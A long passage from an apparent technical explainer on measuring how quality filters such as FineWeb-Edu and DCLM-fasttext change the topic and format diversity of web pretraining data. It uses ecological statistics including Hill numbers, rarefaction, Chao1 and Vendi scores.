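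For formats, by contrast, DCLM-fasttext is the narrower filter. Under FineWeb-Edu, the order-1 number falls by only 6%, while the order-2 number rises slightly and the order-infinity number rises by two fifths. An auditor who wanted to defend FineWeb-Edu could report the order-2 number for formats and say that filtering had made the data more diverse.

Yet the same filter cut user reviews from 1.9% of the data to 0.2%. This barely affects the order-2 count because reviews supplied just 0.4% of the sum of squared shares in the raw corpus. Personal blogs, the most common format, supplied 53%. FineWeb-Edu lowered their share of the data from 22.9% to 16.2%. This made the shares of the most common formats more even, which affected the count more than the changes in the rare formats did.

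Disagreements between orders are common in ecology too. Leinster looked at published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf and found that which site is more diverse depends on the order for at least 53 of the 120 pairs. The usual advice is to publish a diversity profile, the whole curve of the Hill number against *q*. This makes it harder to pick the order that suits a conclusion.

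### The same diversity with different contents

Leinster proves that a full profile contains all the information in a list of shares except which category has which share, a large omission when auditing a filter. If a filter turns a dataset of 90% recipes and 10% legal advice into one of 10% recipes and 90% legal advice, every Hill number stays the same. Hill numbers describe the data that survives, so an auditor who wants to know what the filter removed has to measure that separately.

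Ecologists have found that the number of species at a site can stay stable while the species themselves change. *Cross-continental analysis of coastal biodiversity change* tracked the effective number of species in 66 time series. Only 15 showed a significant trend, and 10 of those were upward, yet species turnover at the sites averaged 29% per year. *Rapid biotic homogenization of marine fish assemblages* likewise found no systematic change in the number of species over 29 years, although the mix of species grew steadily less like the original mix.

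The missing quantity is turnover, meaning how much the shares themselves change. A simple measure is the total variation distance. If a category's share goes from *p* to *p*′,

turnover = ½ Σ |*p*′ − *p*|.

Without the half, each point of share would be counted twice, once as a gain for one category and once as a loss for others. Turnover is therefore the total of all the gains, which equals the total of all the losses. It is also the smallest fraction of the filtered data that one would have to swap for other pages to restore the original mix. *Plant diversity dynamics over space and time in a warming Arctic* uses the Bray–Curtis measure, which gives the same value as turnover when both lists add up to 100%. It also uses the Jaccard index, which depends only on which species are present. Because almost all of the 24 broad topics survive filtering, that index would detect almost no change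 here.

Nine topics gained share in FineWeb-Edu, with the largest gains in Science & Technology (11.7 points), Health (7.8) and History (6.7). The nine gains add up to about 36 points, so topic turnover is about 36%. By the same calculation, FineWeb-Edu replaced 31% of the mix of formats, although the effective number of formats hardly changed.

DCLM-fasttext has a turnover of about 20% for topics and 28% for formats. Its format turnover is lower than FineWeb-Edu's, even though it reduced the effective number of formats more. DCLM-fasttext increased the share of formats that were already common, such as personal blogs and comment sections, whereas FineWeb-Edu moved share from common formats to less common ones.

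The keep rate, *k*, limits turnover. Filtering can multiply a category's share by at most 1/*k*, so a category that ends with share *p*′ must have started with at least *kp*′ and gained at most (1 − *k*)*p*′. The final shares of the growing categories cannot add up to more than 1, so turnover cannot exceed 1 − *k*, which is 85% for both of these filters. A loose filter cannot change the mix as much as a strict one can, so comparisons of turnover are fairest between filters with similar keep rates.

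Turnover, like the higher-order Hill numbers, is insensitive to losses in the tail. In the earlier example, where a filter deleted 1,000 rare categories, turnover is only 1% because the tail made up 1% of the data. The remedy is to list relative retention for each category instead of using a single number, as the next table does for some of the formats.

| Format | Raw share (%) | FineWeb-Edu share (%) | Relative retention | DCLM-fasttext share (%) | Relative retention |
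|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Organizations' "About" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 1.5 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
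| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Personal "About" pages | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

At a keep rate of 15%, these ratios mean that FineWeb-Edu kept less than 2% of the text in user reviews, while DCLM-fasttext kept about 10%. In creative writing, FineWeb-Edu kept about 10% and DCLM-fasttext about 43%. The effective numbers don't show how much of each category a filter kept.

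### Entropy before and after filtering in CuraWeb

CuraWeb is a corpus of two trillion English tokens that the Chinese company Meituan built to filter for quality without losing breadth. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared it with the raw crawl and four other filtered corpora, including DCLM, which DCLM-fasttext helped to produce, NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, and the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma 3. They sorted 50 million documents from each corpus into 26 broad domains and 105 finer ones, and published the entropies in bits. Raising 2 to the power of each entropy gives the effective number of domains.

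| Corpus | Entropy, broad domains | Effective number | Entropy, finer domains | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.442 | 21.7 | 5.917 | 60.4 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.380 | 20.8 | 6.148 | 70.9 |
| DCLM | 4.308 | 19.8 | 6.122 | 69.6 |
| CuraWeb | 4.295 | 19.6 | 6.075 | 67.4 |
| Dolma 3 | 4.086 | 17.0 | 6.034 | 65.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.733 | 13.3 | 5.477 | 44.5 |

FineWeb-Edu's entropy for broad domains is 0.709 bits, or 16%, below Common Crawl's. Since 2^−0.709 is 0.61, its effective number of domains is 39% lower. This fits reasonably well with the 28% fall in the effective number of topics in the worked example, given that the two studies used different categories and that one counted documents and the other tokens. The contrast is sharper at order infinity. FineWeb-Edu's largest domain, science, is 19.0% of the data, which gives an effective number of 5.3, compared with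 11.0 for CuraWeb, whose largest domain, health, is 9.1%.

Common Crawl has the most variety across broad domains, but DCLM has 15% more than Common Crawl across finer domains, where only FineWeb-Edu has less than Common Crawl. Under Leinster's chain rule, the effective number of fine categories at order 1 equals the effective number of broad categories multiplied by an average of the effective numbers inside them. That average is 2.8 for Common Crawl (60.4 divided by 21.7) and 3.5 for DCLM (69.6 divided by 19.8), so DCLM is less even across broad domains but more even within them. This could happen if a few kinds of page, such as shop listings, dominate their domains in the raw crawl and the filter reduces their share.

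So the level of detail can change whether a filter appears to add or remove diversity, and the raw crawl is not the most diverse dataset possible. It is still the natural baseline for an audit because the developer started with it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues also measured the entropy for broad domains after each stage of their own pipeline. It was 4.419 bits after the hand-written rules, 4.428 after a model-based filter, 4.417 after two rounds of removing duplicates, 4.330 after a "value filter", and 4.295 after a final sampling step that favors high-scoring pages. Most of the loss came at the value filter, which drops pages with low combined scores for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning. It lowered entropy by 0.087 bits, compared with 0.035 for the sampling, although Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the sampling. Over these last two steps, the effective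 number of domains fell 8%, from 21.4 to 19.6.

The model-based filter removed about a third of the documents, yet entropy went up slightly. It discards any page that scores too low on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. Adult content, online communities, games and reference pages lost far more than average, while religion and apparel, which Li, Zhou and colleagues describe as long-tail domains, lost hardly anything. (Neither is on the list of 26 broad domains, so both are presumably finer categories.) They say most rejected pages failed because of problems of form, such as garbled text or broken sentences, rather than errors or opinions.

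This is evidence that a filter can remove a great deal of text without affecting rare subjects most, but the mix of subjects still changed. The share of documents in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 19.7% after the first stage to 33.6% in the final corpus. Because of this gain of about 14 points, turnover must be at least about 14% for any set of categories that separates these documents from the rest. The 8% fall in the effective number of domains shows little of this change.

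### What the shares leave out

All of these measures use each category's share of the data, so they don't show how much text is left. If a filter kept 15% of every category, every Hill number would stay the same and turnover would be zero, even though 85% of the text had been removed. A category can also lose text while its share grows. History has the highest relative retention of any topic under FineWeb-Edu, at 4.0, but the filter still discarded about 40% of it. If only a few pages exist on a historical event, the filter may have removed all of them.

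Shares also cannot show what a filter does within a category. To test how much this matters, Wettig and colleagues measured the mix of topics and formats in each filtered dataset, drew random pages from the raw corpus to match that mix, and trained one-billion-parameter models on those pages. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu had raised average benchmark accuracy from 51.6% to 54.2%, and random pages with the same mix reached 53.8%, or 84% of the gain. For DCLM-fasttext, the random pages achieved only 35% of the gain, so most of that filter's benefit came from which pages it chose within each category.

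They also measured how well each model predicted held-out text from the raw corpus, using perplexity, where a higher value means worse predictions. Perplexity was 12.1 for a model trained on unfiltered data and 14.7 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection. It was 12.9 for a model trained on the matching mix of random pages, so the mix reproduced less than a third of the increase. For DCLM-fasttext, the mix reproduced about a fifth. By this measure, most of the difference between the filtered data and the crawl lies within the categories. Some of that difference comes from removing junk, and some may come from removing unusual vocabulary or unpopular opinions. An auditor could not work out how much from a table of 24 topics.

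Hill numbers also treat any two categories as equally different, although extended versions account for similarity. In the basic version, losing one of two nearly identical topics lowers the measured diversity as much as losing a unique topic.

An effective number also can't show whether the lost variety was worth keeping. Under FineWeb-Edu, spam and ads fell from 2.2% to 0.5% of the data, and user reviews fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. The formulas treat these as the same kind of loss, though few developers would. Above order 0, Hill numbers are highest when every category is equally common, but a training set for diagnosing common illnesses doesn't need to contain every disease in equal amounts. In *Metric Hub*, a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) likewise say that entropy can be interpreted only in context. High entropy can be good when it describes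 biological diversity, they note, but in measurements it indicates unpredictable errors.

Benchmark results do not show whether variety helps either. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens from each filtered corpus and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu, the narrowest corpus, had the lowest average, at 44.3%. But Nemotron-CC scored 45.7%, below CuraWeb's 48.1%, despite having a higher effective number of both broad and finer domains. The corpora also differ in how their developers cleaned the text and removed duplicates, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of variety.

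## Separating the filter's effect from the effect of a smaller sample

A filter that keeps a tenth of a corpus loses rare categories even if it selects at random. To find out how much of the loss comes from the filter's selection criteria, an auditor needs a random-subset control, which is a random sample of the original corpus, the same size as the filtered data.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 rare categories with ten documents each, and a filter keeps 10% of the corpus. In a random subset of that size, each document has a 10% chance of surviving, so a category loses all ten with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, and about 3,490 categories disappear. Now suppose the filter keeps only 2% of the documents in these categories, a relative retention of 0.2. If it accepts or rejects each document independently, a category disappears with probability 0.98^10, or 82%, and about 8,170 categories are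 lost. Only the difference between the two losses, about 4,680 categories, is due to the filter's preference.

The number of categories in a random subset would rarely differ from 6,510 by more than 100, so chance hardly affects this comparison. The assumption that documents are kept independently matters much more. A filter that keeps 2% of these documents could keep 2,000 categories by taking one document from each, or 200 by taking all ten from each. The auditor therefore can't infer the number of surviving categories from the retention rate and has to count them.

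### Calculating the control with rarefaction

With labels for the whole corpus, an auditor can calculate the control's expected richness without drawing any subsets. Ecologists call this rarefaction. Let the corpus have *n* documents in *S* categories, with *X* documents in a given category, and let C(*n*, *m*) be the number of ways to choose *m* documents from *n*. Of these subsets, C(*n* − *X*, *m*) contain nothing from the category. The expected number of categories in a random subset of *m* documents is therefore

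*S*(*m*) = *S* − Σ C(*n* − *X*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where the sum runs over all categories. For a category that is small compared with the corpus, the fraction is close to (1 − *m*/*n*)^*X*, which is the 0.9^10 of the example.

*Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) applies the method to spiders in a Massachusetts forest. Plots where researchers had cut and removed the hemlock trees had 252 spiders from 37 species, while plots where they had left the trees to die standing had 168 spiders from 26 species. A random sample of 168 spiders from the logged plots would include about 31.7 species, so the larger sample explains about half of the gap.

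Shrinking the sample this way lowers richness by 14%, but lowers the effective number of species by only 4% at order 1 and 1% at order 2. The control therefore matters most for measures that give the tail the most weight.

### Estimating what a labeled sample misses

Few auditors can label a whole web corpus, so most label a sample of the raw data and one of the filtered data. If both samples have the same number of documents, they don't need a separate random-subset control, because a random sample of a random subset of the raw data is also a random sample of the raw data. But each sample will miss some categories that its dataset contains.

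Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how much a sample misses while breaking codes at Bletchley Park, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate uses singletons, the categories that appear exactly once in the sample. If *f*₁ is the number of singletons and *n* the number of sampled documents,

missing mass = *f*₁ / *n*.

The missing mass is the share of the whole dataset that belongs to categories absent from the sample. The rest is the sample's coverage. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao (2016) repeat Good's intuitive argument for estimating the missing mass. If one more document is drawn and its category is new, it will be a singleton in the enlarged sample. Every document in that sample is equally likely to have been drawn last, so the chance that the last one is a singleton, and therefore the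 missing mass, is roughly *f*₁/*n*.

Take a sample of 100,000 documents with 2,000 categories seen once and 500 seen twice. The missing mass is 2,000/100,000, or 2%. This doesn't reveal how many categories are missing, since 4,000 categories could share the 2%, or four million. The Chao1 estimator gives a minimum, using the number of categories seen twice, *f*₂:

unseen categories ≥ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 2,000² / (2 × 500) = 4,000.

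(The full formula multiplies this by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which makes no practical difference here.)

To see why it works, suppose there are *S* equally rare categories, each with an average of λ documents in a sample of this size. By the Poisson distribution, about *S*e^−λ of them will appear zero times, *S*λe^−λ once and *S*λ²e^−λ/2 twice. Putting the last two numbers into the formula gives *S*e^−λ, the number unseen. If some categories are rarer than others, more will be unseen than the formula predicts, so the result is a lower bound.

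*Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) argues that no formula can recover the true number from the sample alone, because many different communities could produce the same sample. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which estimates how many chants a catalog still lacks, prefers Chao1 partly because it gives a lower bound, which is less likely to exaggerate the value of further cataloging. Chao1 is useful for open-ended categories such as websites or named people. With a fixed list of topics, the auditor can subtract the number seen from the total to find how many are unseen.

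If 4,000 unseen categories share 2% of the data, the average one still accounts for one document in 200,000, or 5,000 documents in a corpus of a billion.

The same counts predict what further labeling would find. If *f*₀ is the estimated number of unseen categories, then labeling *m* more documents should reveal

*f*₀ × [1 − (1 − *f*₁ / (*n**f*₀ + *f*₁))^*m*]

new ones. In the example, doubling the sample would reveal about 1,570. Chao and colleagues trust such predictions only up to about two or three times the original sample. The best-known extrapolation goes much further. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts, Efron and Thisted used Shakespeare's rare words to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 words that he never used. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) returned to Shakespeare's vocabulary with a newer estimator, which came closer to the true counts than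 older ones did, particularly when the additional text was at least as long as the original.

Researchers also apply these methods to language models. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) groups a model's repeated answers by meaning, then uses Good–Turing coverage to estimate how many meanings have not yet appeared. This estimate is undefined if every answer has a different meaning, because coverage is then zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the share of training facts that occur only once to estimate how often a question will be about a fact missing from the training data. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses unseen-species methods to estimate how many theorems models have learned.

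### Equal size and equal coverage

Samples of equal size can badly understate a difference in richness. Suppose the raw data has 10,000 equally common categories and the filtered data has 1,000. A sample of 1,000 documents would contain about 952 categories if drawn from the raw data and 632 if drawn from the filtered data. The filter removed 90% of the categories, but the count falls by only 34%, because the raw sample covers about 10% of its dataset and the filtered sample covers 63%. If the auditor instead labels 10,000 raw documents, both samples cover 63%, and the raw sample contains about 6,320 categories, ten times as many as the filtered one.

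For this reason, Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, recommend comparing samples at equal coverage. One of their examples uses beetles from an old-growth forest site and a regrowth site. The regrowth sample has 976 beetles, 140 species and 70 singletons, so its coverage is about 93%. The old-growth sample has 237 beetles, 112 species and 84 singletons, so its coverage is about 65%. The table shows how the comparison changes when the regrowth sample is cut to match the old-growth sample.

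| Comparison | Regrowth species | Old-growth species |
|---|---|---|
| Samples as collected | 140 | 112 |
| Equal size (237 beetles each) | about 70 | 112 |
| Equal coverage (65% each) | about 31 | 112 |

The old-growth site has fewer species than the other site in the raw count, but 1.6 times as many at equal sample size and 3.6 times as many at equal coverage. To avoid discarding data, Chao and Jost suggest sampling each site until it reaches a chosen coverage. An auditor could likewise label documents from each dataset until singletons fall to, say, 2% of the sample.

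The coverage target has to be strict enough for the tail being measured. In the earlier example, 1,000 rare categories shared 1% of the data, so a sample could reach 99% coverage while containing hardly any of them.

Equal coverage is also the wrong basis for some comparisons. *On species richness and rarefaction* (Shimadzu, 2018) shows that size-based rarefaction reflects changes in a community's composition, while coverage-based rarefaction also reflects changes in its size. In simulations of a shrinking community, coverage-based richness fell along with observed richness, but 85% of the size-based trends were statistically indistinguishable from flat. Equal size is therefore the right choice when an auditor has labels for both complete datasets, because the control is meant to exclude the effect of shrinkage. If the auditor has only small labeled samples and chose their sizes, equal coverage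 gives a better idea of how many times richer one dataset is than the other.

Datasets can rank differently when compared at equal coverage than at equal sample size. In an example from Chao and colleagues, one community has the higher effective number of species at order 1 for every sample size, but the other has the higher number when coverage is between 55% and 80%. An auditor should therefore choose the coverage level before looking at the results.

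### Copies, clusters and false singletons

Near-duplicates distort these estimates even in a random sample, because a page with many copies makes its category look common. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 singletons in the example each had one near-identical copy in the sample. The auditor would then count 1,000 singletons and 1,500 categories seen twice. The estimated missing mass would fall to about 1%, and the Chao1 minimum would fall from 4,000 to 333, although the sample would contain no new content. Auditors should remove duplicates from both datasets in the same way before counting, and draw the random-subset control from the data that entered the filter. Otherwise they will confuse the effect of deduplication with the filter's preference.

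Clustering is a problem when the auditor doesn't choose documents individually. Labeling a few files from a crawl is quicker, but if each file groups pages from the same websites, the pages aren't independent draws. Rare categories then tend to turn up several times or not at all, which leaves too few singletons. Running text is clustered too. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* found that Good–Turing assigns too little probability to unseen word sequences, and suggests that the dependence between neighboring sequences is the cause. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used about 50 million tokens to compare the estimate with how often a familiar phrase is followed by a word that never followed it in training. The estimate tracked this rate but was too low.

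Clustering can also lower the diversity measures that a smaller sample size alone barely affects. *Beyond species-area curves* (Tung, Chave and Levin, 2026) used a mathematical model of species that spread to neighboring sites and found that effective numbers at orders 0, 1 and 2 all grow with the area sampled. By analogy, a sample of a few files from one part of the web could understate diversity at every order.

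One remedy is to treat each website as a sampling unit and record only which categories it contains. Chao1 then becomes *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂), where *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the numbers of categories found on exactly one and exactly two websites. Colwell, Chao and colleagues (2012) found that sampling by unit generally gives lower rarefied richness than sampling by individual, because species cluster in space.

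The same choice affects the control. If each of the 10,000 rare categories sits on a single website, a random 10% of websites keeps about 1,000 of them, and a random 10% of documents keeps 6,510. The right baseline is 1,000 for a filter that accepts or rejects whole sites and 6,510 for one that scores pages. If a page-scoring filter tends to reject a site's pages together, that tendency is part of its preference.

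Labeling errors usually push the estimates the other way. If a classifier wrongly assigns 500 documents to 500 different categories that are otherwise absent from the sample, it adds 500 false singletons. These are only 0.5% of the sample, but they raise the estimated missing mass from 2% to 2.5% and the Chao1 minimum from 4,000 to 6,250.

Biologists face an extreme version, since errors in reading DNA can look like new species. In a sample of viruses from pig feces, 8,025 of 8,833 apparent types were singletons, and Chao1 gave a total of 62,057. Chiu and Chao replace the singleton count with an estimate based on the types seen two, three and four times:

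*f*₁ = 2*f*₂²/(3*f*₃) + 2*f*₂ × [*f*₂/(3*f*₃) − *f*₃/(4*f*₄)].

This reduced the singletons to 2,831 and the total to 10,261. In the simulations, the number of singletons eventually fell as the sample grew if the data were accurate, but kept rising if there was a constant error rate, which suggests that a continued rise is a warning sign of errors.

The correction assumes that only the singletons are unreliable, but a text classifier that repeatedly makes the same mistake will also create false categories of two, three or four documents. The formula can also fail on sparse data, and *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* modified it because it sometimes gave negative results. Deleting all singletons would not help, because the estimated missing mass would then be zero. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* notes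 that one popular DNA-cleaning program removes singletons and another keeps them, so researchers need to report which they used. Researchers whose text pipelines discard very small clusters need to report that too.

### Counting documents or tokens

Developers usually measure datasets in tokens, but Good–Turing and Chao1 need document counts. The tokens in a document all share its topic, so they are not independent draws. If every document has at least two tokens, no category can have a token count of one, so the estimated missing mass is zero no matter how many categories the sample lacks.

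An auditor can estimate the missing share of tokens by dividing the tokens in singleton documents by the tokens in the whole sample. If singleton documents average 300 tokens and all documents average 1,000, a missing mass of 2% of documents corresponds to 0.6% of tokens.

The random control also depends on whether it matches the filtered set in documents or in tokens. Suppose a filter prefers long pages, so that it keeps 10% of documents but 20% of tokens. A random subset with the same number of tokens contains about 20% of the documents and preserves about 8,930 of the 10,000 rare categories, compared with 6,510 for a random 10% of documents. The token-matched control suits questions about a fixed training budget, because developers set budgets in tokens. The document-matched control shows how the filter's selection differs from a random selection of the same number of pages. Auditors should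 report which control they use.

### Resampling whole websites

Even in a random sample, many documents may come from the same large websites, and one site can supply most of a rare category. A confidence interval that treats those pages as independent will be too narrow if the auditor wants to generalize to other sites. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples websites:

1. Group the sampled documents by website.
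2. Draw the same number of websites at random, with replacement, and include all the sampled documents from each one every time it is drawn.
3. Recalculate the category's relative retention.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When comparing data before and after filtering, the auditor should use the same draw of websites for both, since the filtered pages are a subset of the raw ones.

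Clustering by site can make the estimate of a category's share much less precise. If each site contributes *b* documents, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two documents from the same site in whether they belong to the category. With ten documents per site and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large, so 100,000 documents give about the same precision as 18,000 independent ones.

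This bootstrap works for shares and retention but not for richness or Chao1. Each draw leaves out about 37% of the websites, along with any category found only on those sites. It also includes about 26% of the websites more than once, which makes singletons look like repeats. Chao and colleagues avoid this by first estimating the number of unseen species and then accounting for them in the resampling. Their method also works with sampling units, so an auditor can use websites as the units instead of individual documents.

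### How many documents to label

Suppose a category makes up 0.01% of the raw data and 0.005% of the filtered data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p* + *p*′) / (*p* − *p*′)²

documents from each dataset, where *p* and *p*′ are the two shares. This comes to about 470,000 documents from each, with around 47 from the category in the raw sample and 24 in the filtered one. For any halving of a rare category, the formula simplifies to 47/*p*, so a category at 0.1% needs only 47,000. With 50 million documents per corpus, the number that Li, Zhou and colleagues labeled for CuraWeb, an auditor could detect a halving at about one document in a million.

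These figures assume independent documents and perfect labels. Clustering that multiplies the variance by 5.5 would raise the requirement from 470,000 to about 2.6 million. Without clustering, testing 100 categories at once would raise it from 470,000 to about 1.1 million, because each test would need a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

When the auditor can run the filter, searching the raw data for documents in the category and counting how many survive takes much less work. If the filter keeps 10% of the corpus and halves the category's share, it keeps 5% of the category. About 240 documents are enough to detect this, since the filter would keep around 12 of them instead of 24. The documents should come from many different websites, and the search must not favor those the filter is more likely to keep. For example, a search for technical terms might find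 encyclopedia articles about a bee parasite but miss beekeepers' forum posts about it.

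## Measuring variety without categories

Writing styles and shades of opinion have no agreed list of categories. An auditor can make one, but two essays that differ slightly about beekeeping may then fall into different categories, and an ordinary Hill number would count them as entirely different. The auditor can instead measure how similar the items are to one another and calculate diversity from those similarities.

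### Counting similar species as less than two

Leinster describes an extension of Hill numbers, from a 2012 paper with Christina Cobbold, that needs a similarity *Z* for every pair of species. It runs from 0 for species with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. The ordinariness of species *i* is its average similarity to a random individual from the community:

*o*_i = Σ *Z*_ij *p*_j,

where the sum runs over all species *j*. A rare butterfly is still ordinary if it closely resembles a common one. The diversity of order *q* is

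*D* = (Σ *p*_i × *o*_i^(*q* − 1))^(1/(1 − *q*)).

If different species have nothing in common, each species' ordinariness equals its share, and the formula reduces to the standard Hill number. For two equally common species with similarity *z*, the formula gives 2/(1 + *z*) at every order. A similarity of 0.5 gives 1.33 effective species, and a similarity of 0.95 gives 1.03, so two nearly identical species count as almost one.

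Taking similarity between species into account can reverse a comparison. Leinster compares butterflies counted in the canopy and the understorey of a rain forest in Ecuador. By the ordinary order-2 number, the canopy has 3.7 effective species and the understorey 3.2. If species of the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, the canopy has 2.4 and the understorey 2.8. The canopy's number falls more because three species of one genus make up 72% of its butterflies.

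The result depends on how the auditor defines similarity. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* defines the similarity of two landmarks as 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of links between them in Wikidata, a public database. Two churches in Vienna are three links apart, and a church and the opera house are four, so the similarities are 0.25 and 0.20. In equal proportions, the two churches would count as 1.60 landmarks and the church and opera house as 1.67, a smaller difference than many people would expect.

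At order 2, the diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of two random pages. An auditor can therefore estimate it from random pairs of pages without assigning any page to a category.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that also works on individual items. It starts from a matrix of the similarities between every two of *n* items, with 1s on the diagonal. Divide every entry by *n* and find the eigenvalues, λ, of the result. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) Each one measures how much of the sample lies along one independent direction of variation. With a suitable similarity function, they are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of category shares in the order-1 Hill number:

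Vendi score = e^(−Σ λ ln λ).

If two items have a similarity of 0.5, dividing their similarity matrix by 2 gives the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives 0.75 times that vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 0.25 times that vector, so the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.216 + 0.347 = 0.562, and the score is e^0.562, or about 1.75.

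The Leinster–Cobbold number for the same two items is 1.33. The reason for the gap is clearest at order 2, where the Vendi version is 1 divided by the average *squared* similarity, or 1.6. Squaring turns 0.5 into 0.25, so moderate similarities reduce the score less. Both measures give 1 for identical items and 2 for completely different ones, but an auditor shouldn't compare scores from one with scores from the other.

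For text, similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two pages' embeddings, the vectors described earlier. Using a different similarity measure can change which kind of variety the score measures. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calculates one Vendi score from short word sequences to measure variety of wording, and another from embeddings to measure variety of meaning.

Cosine similarity also limits the score. If each embedding has *d* numbers, the matrix has at most *d* eigenvalues above zero, so the score cannot exceed *d*. MiniLM, a popular embedding model, produces 384 numbers per text. A sample covering a thousand unrelated subjects could score no more than 384, so the score is not a count of subjects.

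### Choosing the order

Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the score to every order by putting the eigenvalues into the general Hill formula:

Vendi score of order *q* = (Σ λ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)).

If a sample consists of groups of identical items, and the groups have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are exactly the groups' shares of the sample. The Vendi scores then equal the ordinary Hill numbers, so detecting the loss of rare items again requires a low order.

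Real items are never identical within a group, though, which limits how low the order can go. Pasarkar and Dieng simulated a small molecule that takes a particular shape in about 1% of samples, then removed every sample with that shape. The scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed substantially, but those of very low and very high orders hardly changed. At an order near 0, the many tiny eigenvalues from minor variation among ordinary molecules probably outweigh the rare shape's contribution. Web pages also vary within every group, so an order of about 0.5 seems a better starting point than 0.1.

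### Choosing training data by leverage

The same mathematics can select data as well as measure it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, add documents that differ most from those they have already selected. A document's leverage is

leverage = Σ *z*_i² / (σ_i² + *c*),

where *z*_i is the length of its embedding along direction *i*, σ_i² is the share of the selected data along that direction, and *c* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose 99% of the selected data lies along one direction and 1% along another. A document along the common direction has a leverage of about 1, and a document along the rare one has a leverage of about 100.

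Ma and colleagues started with about 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, which they had cleaned with rules and deduplicated but not filtered for quality. They embedded the first 512 tokens of each document. From each batch of 1,024 documents, they picked a few at random and then repeatedly added those with the highest leverage until they had 40% or 50% of the batch. They trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from each selection, from random documents, and from the top 40% of documents by DCLM-fasttext score.

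The Vendi score was 168.1 for random documents, 178.9 for DCLM-fasttext's selection and 203.8 for the leverage selection. By this measure, DCLM-fasttext increased diversity, although Ma and colleagues, who tested it, argue that quality filtering often causes "diversity collapse". The filter may have removed many similar pages, such as shop listings.

Bits per byte measures how well each model predicted code. It is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a test program using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The model trained on filtered web data scored 2.67, about 4% higher than the 2.56 of the model trained on the leverage selection, but lower than the 2.73 of the model trained on the random selection. On seven general benchmarks, the model trained on filtered data had the highest average score, 50.2%, compared with 48.9% for leverage and 47.7% for random selection.

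Adding real code to the training data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Ma and colleagues tried three sets of code, each making up 30% of the mixture. With all three, the model predicted code 1 to 2% worse when the web data was filtered than when it came from the 40% leverage selection. Filtered web data gave better results than random web data with two of the sets and slightly worse results with the third.

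They also used a simple classifier to count the code-related documents that each method kept from a pool of about 30 million. The next table includes three more quality filters: NemoCurater, QuRater (the scoring model from *QuRating*) and Dolma 3's classifier. Relative retention is each method's count divided by the count for random selection. The last column is for models trained on 70% web data and 30% code.

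| Selection method | Code documents kept | Relative retention | Bits per byte on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 1,879 | 1.87 | 0.625 |
| DCLM-fasttext | 1,544 | 1.54 | 0.637 |
| NemoCurater | 1,378 | 1.37 | 0.638 |
| Random | 1,003 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| QuRater | 837 | 0.83 | 0.640 |
| Dolma 3's classifier | 712 | 0.71 | 0.656 |

Random selection kept 40% of everything, so the pool held about 2,500 code documents, or one in 12,000. Code is therefore a tail category, and two of the four quality filters increased its share. DCLM-fasttext probably did so because 18% of the OpenHermes examples it was trained on involve code, by Ma and colleagues' count. Only the model trained on the Dolma 3 classifier's selection predicted code worse than the model trained on the random selection. QuRater kept fewer code documents than random selection did, yet its model predicted code slightly better, so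 the number of code documents doesn't fully explain how well a model predicts code.

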